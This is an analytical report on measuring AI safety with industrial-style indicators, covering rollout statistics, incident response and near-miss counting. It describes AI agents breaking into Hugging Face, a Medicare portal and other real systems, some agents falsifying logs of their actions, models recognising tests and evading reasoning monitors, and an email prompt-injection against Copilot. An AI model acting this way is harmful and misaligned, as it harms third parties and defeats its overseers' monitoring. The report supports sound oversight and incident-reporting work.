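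Earlier account-monitoring figures also stop being a reliable baseline when the model changes. A new model may attract different customers and lead existing ones to use the service differently, so the share of accounts that the software flags can change even if the level of abuse does not. The 5 per cent tolerance for successful appeals suggested by Anthropic's earlier figures would likewise be hard to interpret after a release that changed who was using the service.

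After a model changes, leading indicators are easier to restore than lagging ones. Anthropic's retrained classifier took an hour or two to evaluate, so a developer can rerun its test sets on each new model before release. Lagging indicators depend on failures in service, which accumulate only with time. If attackers find a universal jailbreak every 40 days on average, a model has a 59 per cent chance of a clean record after 21 days, the interval between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. If they find one every 20 days, the chance is still 35 per cent. Three weeks without a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that one version is safer than another.

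Rerunning the tests also works only if the model behaves in the test as it would in service. Unlike a circuit breaker, a model may recognise that it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was under evaluation, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The blogger thezvi predicts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that later versions will recognise tests even more reliably and that this monitoring will lose much of its value. The reported change already makes scores harder to compare, because a better result might mean a better model or one that is more aware of the test.

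OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulated deployment, using Codex traffic from OpenAI's own staff. This test resembles real work more closely than invented questions do, though employees may not use the tool as the public does.

### Comparing the old model with the new one

A developer doesn't need last year's baseline if it can measure a new one when it changes the model. In a staged rollout with random assignment, some users get the new version while similar users keep the old one, and staff compare the two groups. Both groups use the service in the same week, under the same monitoring and during the same news events, so a difference between them probably comes from the model. This addresses the problem of stability well. Few chemical plants could do the same, because they rarely have two identical tank farms to compare.

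Whether chance decides the order in which customers get access matters more than the order itself. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model would go first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying subscribers over the following days. This limits the damage from a serious fault, but the first organisations differ from ordinary subscribers, so a comparison between the two groups would be unreliable. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that both models arrived in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the developer interface on the same day. OpenAI may still have run small comparisons beforehand, as it did for GPT-4o.

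The main limit is statistical. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the new version fails twice as often as the old one. It chooses a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, so the test raises a false alarm one time in twenty when the versions are equally safe. It sets the power at 80 per cent, so the test detects a real doubling four times in five. Let *m* be the number of failures it expects from the old version's group. If the failure rate has doubled, it expects 2*m* from a group of the same size on the new version.

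When failures are independent, the square root of their count has a standard deviation of about 0.5, unless the count is very small. The difference between the two groups' square roots therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.71. If the old version is expected to fail *m* times and the new one 2*m* times, the square roots differ by √(2*m*) − √*m*, which is 0.414√*m*. The chosen test needs a difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations, so 0.414√*m* = 2.8 × 0.71, and *m* is about 23. The developer has to wait until the old version has failed about 23 times and a new version that is twice as dangerous would have failed about 46 times.

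How long this takes depends on how rare the failures are. The times below assume 500 million users who each hold one conversation a week.

| Failure rate of the old version | Conversations needed per group | Time with 1% of users in each group | Time with half of users in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 million | 3 days | Under 2 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 230 million | 46 weeks | 6 days |
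| 1 in 1 billion | 23 billion | 88 years | 92 weeks |

Real users hold more conversations than this, which shortens every time in the table. But at ten conversations per user per week, detecting the rarest failures would still take nine weeks with half of all users on the new version. By then, a developer on Anthropic's schedule would have released another model. Giving a version to half of all users to find out whether it is dangerous also defeats the purpose of a staged rollout.

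These figures also assume that staff notice every failure. If they notice one in ten, they need ten times as many conversations. If the new version's failures are harder to spot, the comparison can make it look safer than it is. A model that fails twice as often as its predecessor would produce the same count if staff noticed half as large a share of its failures. This could happen with models that omit obstacles from their reports, since the user who receives the report is often the person who would have noticed the failure.

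Smaller changes are harder to detect. By the same method, finding a 10 per cent rise in the failure rate would take about 1,650 failures in the old version's group. A developer could approve ten successive versions, each failing 10 per cent more often than the last, and end up with one that fails 2.6 times as often as the original model. Comparing each new version with an older reference model as well as its immediate predecessor would guard against this.

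For rare failures, a developer can follow Hopkins's recommendation and count a more common precursor. If the old version answers 2 per cent of a set of harmful test requests, between 1,100 and 1,200 requests per version are enough to reveal a doubling. A test of this size costs little and can finish before release. OpenAI made this kind of comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test because its agents had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face.

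The GPT-4o update also had an A/B test, which was large enough to show that people liked the new version but did not measure flattery. Adding users would only have made it more certain that people liked the update. OpenAI later concluded that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A rollout that lasts a few days is poorly suited to detecting harms that build up over months, such as emotional reliance on the model.

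Deliberate misuse also invalidates the comparison. The calculation treats failures as independent events spread across users, but one person with a working jailbreak can cause all 23 in an afternoon, all in whichever group their account was assigned to. An attacker whom the old version refuses can also keep opening accounts until one is assigned to the new version. If that version is weaker, the attacker can find out before the developer does.

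## Responding to AI incidents

OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o update was an incident response. HSE's counterpart to incident response is emergency arrangements, which HSE measures by how well the response worked instead of how bad the accident was.

### What HSE measures in an emergency

The desired outcome on HSE's storage site is that a major incident does as little damage as possible. The lagging indicator is the number of elements of the emergency procedure that fail to work to their designed standard. The critical elements include raising the alarm, shutting down and isolating equipment, starting the fire pumps, evacuating the site, and contacting neighbours and the emergency services. The two leading indicators are the share of shutdown and isolation systems that work when tested and the share of staff and contractors who take the correct action in an emergency.

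One reason for this choice is that major incidents are rare at any one site. HSE adds that it is hard to tell whether an accident did more damage than it should have, because that requires estimating what a good response would have achieved. Scoring the procedure avoids both problems. The procedure has many parts with clear outcomes, such as whether a pump starts. One fire therefore gives several results, and an exercise can give them without a fire.

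HSE rejects the share of staff trained in emergency arrangements and the share of exercises held on schedule as indicators because, like punctual inspections, they do not show whether the system works.

Pairing the two kinds of indicator is weaker here than for other controls. Where real emergencies are rare, the results for both must come mostly from tests and exercises, so a valve that sticks in a drill worsens both. AI developers currently have more real events to learn from. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October 2026 OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools.

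### Two incidents at OpenAI

On 11 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the developer platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and did not know which model the attacker had used.

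The rest of the timeline comes from OpenAI's August technical report. On 17 July the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI staff to one of their own tests. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its response. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's agents were probably involved. It disclosed this publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

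The second incident began before the first but came to light after it. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* takes these dates from government documents. The email came 83 days after the breach, or 84 counting from 18 June, the American date. OpenAI says the agent did not access any personal health records, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

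| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 July | 19 June |
| Victim noticed | By 13 July | 11 September, on reading OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI noticed its part | 20 July, 9 days after access | By 12 August, up to 54 days after access |
| Victim closed the way in | 13 July | 15 September |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July, the day it found the link | 10 September, at least 29 days after it noticed |

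Neither incident involved a released product. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack mainly to an internal research model running under reduced safeguards. The released model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but without the protections applied to customers' use. The Medicare agent also used an unreleased model. The incidents therefore provide no evidence of how well misuse classifiers or account bans work. OpenAI argues that its products are safer than its test setups. In later experiments, running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also ran its automated reviewer on records of the attack, and the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI produced both results itself, after it knew what to look for.

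The incidents are better evidence about the response, since a company probably relies on many of the same people and alerts to handle incidents in a product. But product incidents would be harder to handle. Withdrawing a released model interrupts its users' work, whereas stopping a test affects a few researchers, and OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer relied on it. OpenAI also kept extensive records of its tests. An operator that deleted customers' conversations after 30 days, the minimum Anthropic sets for its most capable models, might have had no evidence left by 12 August.

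Outsiders have only partly checked OpenAI's account. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did, but not OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says the report notes any redactions that were important to its conclusions. Hugging Face's disclosure supports the dates of the attack, but OpenAI is the only source for the times of its internal alerts and decisions.

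### Stopping the harm

HSE's method suits containment because the times of the alert and the response are both recorded. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. Management could set a tolerance of, say, two hours, and investigate each time the response took longer.

Containment also has to be complete. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that every workload using that family of research models was shut down, but it later found another copy and shut it down on 29 July. HSE would count the incomplete shutdown as an element that failed to perform, if OpenAI had set a standard for it. Staff could test the same element in a drill by choosing a model, ordering a full stop and counting the copies still running an hour later.

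The earlier alerts show how staff decisions can fail. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, staff took the affected system offline the same day. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents had reached the public internet again. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

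HSE's indicator for staff who take the correct action is meant to catch errors like these, but it works only if someone has already written down what the correct action is. OpenAI is now developing triggers that define which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, and specifying who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. If no rule required the on-call staff to stop the run on 27 June, the count of failed elements would have stayed at zero. HSE lists an emergency plan that "covers all relevant operations" among its critical elements, but none of the indicators it selects measures this. A developer whose models keep producing new kinds of incident would need to add one, such as the number of incidents that the plan did not cover.

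The five and a half hours also do not measure how quickly OpenAI contained the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack had ended six days earlier. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but does not know why so many ended at once. Hugging Face shut out the rest. A manager who averaged OpenAI's containment times would have no figure for its most serious incident, or would use one from a different event.

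When the damage is on someone else's system, a late warning also delays containment. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could not contain the problem alone, because only Services Australia could close the hole in its portal. The hole stayed open for 88 days after the agent used it. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI noticed, at least 29 more before it emailed the agency, and 5 while the agency found the message, confirmed the fault and took the portal offline. Anyone else who found the hole could have used it in the meantime.

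### Telling the people affected

The time taken to notify the affected organisation is just as easy to measure, and it differed sharply between the two incidents. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the link, but took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. One difference is that Hugging Face had already disclosed its incident publicly and was looking for the culprit, whereas Services Australia had noticed nothing. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

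A third incident supports the less flattering explanation, that OpenAI is slower when nobody is asking. According to Nolan (2026), a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. However, these are only three cases, and the Medicare breach emerged from a very large review that may have left staff with many incidents to assess at once.

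Kwon said that OpenAI now notifies an affected organisation even before it fully understands what happened. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. Anthropic, which disclosed in July that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems, told the hearing that it would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". Either promise could become the tolerance for a safety indicator that tracks how quickly a company notifies those affected.

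The interval should end when somebody who can act has the message, because an indicator that stops when the email is sent misses any delay after that. OpenAI wrote to an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public, and nobody there read the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and its National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email.

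A chemical site can prepare to contact its neighbours in an emergency, because it knows who they are and can keep their telephone numbers. An agent with internet access can end up on almost any organisation's systems, so an AI developer can't list all the possible victims in advance, but it can keep contacts at national cybersecurity agencies. In this case, Services Australia informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, on 15 September, and the directorate contacted OpenAI the next day.

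### Legal deadlines

Several governments have set reporting deadlines, which work like tolerances that a company's managers cannot loosen. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

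The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if someone may have died because of it and 2 if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires only that providers report "without undue delay", but a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, including 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

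OpenAI has also set its own disclosure targets. An Australian ministerial adviser, citing press reports, wrote on 18 September that the company would publish incidents within 6 business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. The table applies each limit to the Medicare breach as if the period had started on 12 August, whether or not the rule covered the breach.

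| Rule | Limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | 15 August |
| EU code of practice, cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | 17 August |
| California | 15 days | 27 August |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days | 27 August |
| OpenAI's target, minor investigation needed | 12 business days | 28 August |
| OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 29 days | 10 September |

OpenAI would have missed every one, but most of the rules probably did not apply. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt in either case. One category needs no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

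The Hugging Face agents come closer to that category, because some tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small successful alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Lawyers could argue about whether the alterations deceived the developer or only an automated grader.

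Under these rules, the report also goes to a public authority, so a developer could meet all of them without telling the victim. A report to an office in California would not have closed a portal in Australia. The EU lets a provider of a high-risk system file an incomplete first report and finish it later, which fits Kwon's lesson. METR suggests something similar for investigations. A full one might take weeks or months, but a narrower first one could establish the basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the hearing that they would welcome it.

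The deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident, so none of them covers the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. A company that rarely checks its records is therefore unlikely to miss a deadline.

### Noticing

Time to detect can be measured only after an incident has come to light, so the average leaves out incidents that stay hidden. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, using language models to sort through its security data. OpenAI had records of its agents' activity but did not connect them to the intrusion until a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

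Better detection can even increase the mean detection time. Suppose a developer finds ten incidents in a quarter, on average three days after each began. If it then searches its old records and finds five more that are 200 days old on average, its mean detection time rises from 3 days to 69, although it now knows about more of its failures. OpenAI is in roughly this position. It is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and in the week before the hearing it said that searching its records for such incidents was costing more than $500,000 a day. A manager who judged the search by mean detection time would have a reason to end it.

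Sorting incidents by start date helps a little, but recent months will then look best because the incidents that take longest to discover have not been found yet. The company does not know how many real incidents occur, so a fairer measure needs incidents whose number and start times it already knows. Staff could stage a hundred harmless breaches a year, without warning the people on call, and record how many set off an alert within an hour. This is the nearest equivalent to HSE's tests of shutdown systems. Like planted test accounts, the staged breaches would cover only the kinds that staff had thought of.

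OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and an alarm sounds if one interacts with the internet in ways it should not. Kwon credited this monitoring for the faster warning to New South Wales. The alarm should shorten the time it takes to detect the kind of incident the company has already had, but it doesn't show how many incidents of other kinds go unnoticed.

### Rehearsal

There is little published evidence of rehearsal. OpenAI promises regular automated security testing in its plan of action, and it recommends that organisations use their own AI agents to keep trying to break their defences, but these measures test the barriers rather than the response to an incident. The plan's section on incident response covers triggers, ownership and decision rights, but it includes no exercises, no target time for stopping a model and no check that staff follow the new rules under pressure.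 HSE's two leading indicators would require all of these. The best evidence on OpenAI's response comes from the emergencies themselves. There have been enough of them to learn from, but they are a harmful way to test a procedure.

Hugging Face found a fault in its own response that a drill could have revealed. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the agents had done, and they first tried leading commercial models. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident.

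The company also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, which suggests its response was slower then. A test alert sent on a Saturday night would have shown whether weekend cover was slower.

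## Harms and near misses that nobody reports

An operator can respond to a failure only after somebody notices it. Noticing is rarely the hard part at a chemical site, where even a leak that nobody sees shows up later as liquid missing from the stock. When a language model explains how to make a poison, nothing goes missing to reveal the failure. The answer is logged among millions of similar ones, and the operator can't see what the user does next.

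### What counts as a near miss

HSE wants companies to count near misses because chance often decides whether a failed control ends in a minor event or a catastrophe. Its guide uses a model from the psychologist James Reason, in which each control is a barrier with holes in it, and a major accident happens when the holes line up. In a near miss, one barrier fails and something else, possibly only luck, prevents the harm.

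The forum post *The Need for an Effective AI Incident Reporting Framework* uses a simpler definition, in which an incident is when an AI causes harm, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, and a near miss is when an AI could have caused harm. This is too broad for counting near misses, because almost any conversation with a capable model could have caused harm. HSE's definition is easier to apply because it requires a control to have failed.

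| Event | Did a control fail? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocks a request for help with a pathogen | No | The operator, automatically |
| The model gives the help, and the user does nothing with it | Yes: a near miss | Probably nobody |
| The model gives the help, and the user tries to make a weapon and fails | Yes: a near miss | Perhaps the police |
| The model gives the help, and the user hurts people | Yes: a harm | The victims, who may not know that AI played a part |

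A blocked request shows the control working, but if the same user rewords the question and gets an answer, that answer is a near miss. Near misses are hardest to count when a user gets accurate help building something dangerous and then loses interest. The control has failed as badly as if the user had built it, but there is no victim to report the failure, the user has no reason to, and the operator's filter has already passed the answer as harmless.

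HSE also recommends reporting by exception, so that managers hear about a control only when it fails and aren't overwhelmed with data. If an AI operator's filters missed everything, its managers would receive no reports under that rule.

Some near misses at AI organisations fit the chemical pattern. METR (2026) describes two attacks on its systems. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's public infrastructure and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR treated both attacks as near misses and spent more on security. It could do so because both attacks targeted systems that it owned and monitored.

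### The breaches that Anthropic found by looking

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

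In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and Claude used that company's stolen credentials to get further into its infrastructure. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

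On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, which prompted Anthropic to start checking its own tests on 23 July. Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,006 runs, found suspicious transcripts the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had held evidence of it for about three months before it looked.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known the machines were online. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package after about an hour, but apparently nobody linked it to Anthropic.

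On 22 July, a count of known breaches would have been zero. A badly chosen leading indicator could also have shown no problem. The prompts in all six runs told the model that it was offline, so an inspector who checked only the prompts would have passed every run. Trying to load a web page from the test machine would have exposed the fault immediately. Anthropic lists careful checks of internet access and real-time monitoring of the logs among the measures that could have prevented the breaches or made them less likely.

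To save time, Anthropic had used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agents missed a set from other tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth breach, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had committed in January. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

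The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the scan. The review found the same four breaches and no others of similar or worse severity. There may have been milder cases, which HSE would also count, because a model that reaches the internet from a sealed test has got past a control even if it harms nobody.

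Like OpenAI's incidents, these breaches did not test the safeguards on released products, but they show how unreliable a count can be. Anthropic's count was wrong twice, even though it had kept transcripts from months earlier and was free to search them.

### Collections built from public accounts

Several outside organisations try to count AI harms, and two well-known collections are the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from the public, and the AI Incidents Monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is the monitor's entry on the Anthropic case. It includes an AI-generated summary and classifies the event as an incident because the malfunction directly caused the unauthorised access. The entry, dated 1 September, covers three organisations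 and the months from April to July. Collections that rely on public accounts cannot include what those accounts leave out, and this entry omits the January breach, which was disclosed eight days later.

*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that incident collections which can't legally guarantee confidentiality mainly hold incidents that received media attention. News coverage favours large companies, dramatic harm and victims who are willing to talk. It will mostly leave out small firms that never find out how an intruder got their passwords, and nearly all near misses, because news outlets rarely cover events that caused no harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation, healthcare and industrial operations, by contrast, have formal reporting systems that gather extensive data on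 near misses as well as accidents. Investigators there can study single cases closely and also look for patterns across many.

Comparing two collections of incidents gives a rough idea of how many are missing from both. Suppose one lists 300 incidents, another lists 200, and 150 appear in both. The first contains three-quarters of the second's incidents, so if the two were compiled independently, it probably contains about three-quarters of all incidents. That puts the total at about 400. Together they list 350, so about 50 are missing. But two collections that draw on the same newspapers are not independent. An incident in one is more likely to be in the other, so the overlap is too large and the estimate of 400 is too low. Harms that no journalist hears about have almost no chance of appearing in either collection.

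### Why harm stays out of sight

An operator can count a harm only if somebody notices it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which security researchers hid instructions in an email and extracted sensitive data without the user's knowledge. A real victim of this attack would not have known there was anything to report.

Whoever notices a harm must also recognise that AI was involved. A fraud victim sees a persuasive message but can't tell whether a model wrote it. Somebody must then link the harm to a particular operator. The harm usually happens off the platform, as it did at Tumbler Ridge. The operator may have deleted the logs by the time anyone asks, or may have agreed never to keep them. If the culprit ran an open-weight model on a private computer, no operator has logs to search.

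Finally, the person who has made the link must tell someone. A company that reports its own failure may face a lawsuit, a government investigation or bad press, and an employee who reports it may lose their job.

A harm is counted only if it passes every stage, so the detection rate is the product of the rates at each stage. Suppose victims notice half of all harms and recognise AI's part in 40 per cent of those. Somebody links half of the recognised cases to an operator, and one in ten of the linked cases is reported. The detection rate is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. All four figures are invented, but none is extreme.

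The rate is probably lower still for the harms that matter most, because people who plan serious harm try to hide it. Serious harms can also go undetected when nobody intends to deceive. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. They caught the other incidents in the test but missed the PyPI attack, which worried the company most. Mythos 5 had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor's assessment adopted that conclusion.

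### What a count of zero is worth

The effect of a low detection rate can be calculated. If each of *n* cases independently has the same small chance *p* of a failure, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to *e*^(−*np*). A clean record makes large values of *p* implausible, though it doesn't prove that *p* is zero. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only one time in twenty. Setting *e*^(−*np*) equal to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3.0, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

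This assumes that the operator sees every failure. If it sees only a share *d* of them, the chance that a case produces a recorded failure is *pd*, and the bound becomes 3/(*nd*). The table shows the result for a million conversations without a recorded failure.

| Detection rate | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 per million |
| 50% | 6 per million |
| 10% | 30 per million |
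| 1% | 300 per million |

A million conversations at a 1 per cent detection rate provide as much evidence as 10,000 with perfect detection. If the operator has no estimate of *d*, it cannot calculate the bound.

Anthropic's tests show how far off the simple version can be. Before the search, the company had 141,006 runs and no known breaches, which would put the failure rate below about 21 per million. The search found six runs with breaches, or 43 per million. The true rate was at least twice the supposed maximum, because nobody had searched the transcripts for this kind of event and *d* had been close to zero. (Four of the six runs came from the same test, so they are not independent, but that doesn't rescue the original bound.)

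In August 2026, METR also reported that a scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It rightly called the scan initial and promised a fuller account. To estimate a rate from this result, a reader would need to know how many runs METR scanned and what share of real breaches the scan would have caught.

HSE's review rule doesn't apply when the leading and lagging indicators both look good, and a manager will normally conclude that the control works. The strength of that conclusion depends on *d*, the share of failures that staff notice. Suppose a manager initially thinks a control is equally likely to be sound or to fail 20 times a year, and then sees a year with no recorded failures. If staff notice half of all failures, the chance that the control is faulty drops to about one in 22,000. If they notice one in twenty, it drops only to 27 per cent. If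 they notice one in a hundred, it is still 45 per cent, barely below the 50 per cent the manager started with.

Good leading indicators justify a more optimistic starting point, provided they measure the control closely and the tests behind them are up to date.

### Planting cases

An operator can measure *d* by planting failures and counting how many its staff and software find. If it mixes 200 staged cases of abuse into ordinary traffic and the monitors catch 120, the detection rate is 60 per cent. If the same monitors caught 300 real cases in that period, there were probably about 500, of which about 200 were missed.

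Sampling error matters little. With 200 planted cases, the 95 per cent range for the detection rate is roughly 53 to 67 per cent, which puts the real total between about 450 and 565. The larger risk is that real cases are harder to detect than planted ones. If the monitors catch only 30 per cent of real cases, there were 1,000 and the monitors missed 700.

The mix of cases can also distort the estimate. For example, half of the 200 planted cases might be crude and half well disguised, with the monitors catching 90 of the crude ones and 30 of the disguised ones. The overall detection rate is still 60 per cent. If the 300 real detections were 270 crude cases and 30 disguised ones, the true total would be about 400 (300 crude and 100 disguised). If they were 150 of each, it would be about 667, of which 500 would be disguised. An operator should therefore estimate the total for each kind separately,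 and should expect most missed cases to be of the kind the monitors catch least often.

Old incidents make better test cases than invented ones, since they show what real failures look like. Anthropic tested its safeguards against its own past incidents. It reports that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three July incidents, and that those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. These results are useful, but Anthropic ran the tests after it knew what had gone wrong.

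The wider search is a rough check of the same sort, because it found all four known breaches again. But with only four to find, a search that detected just half of such breaches would still find them all one time in 16, and the people who designed this one already knew about them. All four also came from one supplier's tests and involved the same kind of fault, and a breach with a different cause might look different in a transcript.

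Planted test cases can measure only what happens inside the operator's own systems. Nobody can stage a poisoning to see whether a report of it reaches the company whose model gave the harmful advice.

### Reading cases at random

Random audits avoid unrealistic test cases because they sample real conversations. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each conversation could read 10,000 in about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work. If the reviewer recognises every failure and finds none, the upper bound on the failure rate is 300 per million conversations. Finding no failures in a million conversations with a 1 per cent detection rate gives the same bound.

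Sampling works well for common failures. If a model gives dangerously wrong medical advice in one health conversation out of 200, a sample of 2,000 should contain about ten examples. For rare failures, even a large sample can miss many cases. The first stage of Anthropic's wider search set aside about 472 million transcripts that showed no sign of internet access. If an audit of 3,000 of them found no breaches, that would be consistent with up to 472,000 breaches in the rest. A clean audit of a million would still be consistent with up to about 1,400.

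Those figures also hold only if the reader misses nothing, but conversations often lack the fact that would reveal a user's purpose. Audits also reduce privacy, since nearly everyone in the sample will have done nothing wrong. Software can read far more than people can and spares users a human reader, but its own detection rate limits the result, and the operator must again plant cases to measure that rate.

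### Reporting in confidence

Aviation has long had a way to learn about failures that no instrument records. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and licensed commercial pilot, describes flying into restricted airspace. Radio interference had hidden part of an instruction, and he believed he had permission. Nothing happened, but he reported it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and has no power to punish pilots. The system protects the reporter's identity, and a prompt report gives limited immunity for an accidental violation.

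According to a newsletter from the company TinyFish, a pilot must report within ten days, and the immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* reports that the American system collects information that often reaches nobody by other routes, and that seven other countries have systems modelled on it.

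In August 2026 the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* put forward something similar for AI, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. It is a draft for public comment, and no system is running yet. Its principles include confidential reporting of security incidents and near misses, and analysis aimed at learning instead of blame. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report any unauthorised access by an AI system to a third party's system, along with certain near misses. They would send a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days.

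The draft says that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". The Anthropic breaches would be reportable under that rule, even though the models had been told they were in a simulation.

Accascina and TinyFish both say that SAFE lacks an independent body to receive reports. The Linux Foundation lists independent governance among its principles, but TinyFish says that reports would go to the alliance of companies behind the proposal, and Accascina finds no public institution in the draft that could fill NASA's role. TinyFish adds that SAFE offers no legal protection to a company that discloses. Accascina wants individual reports kept confidential and their lessons published by default, because people outside the alliance also build AI systems and will otherwise repeat the same mistakes.

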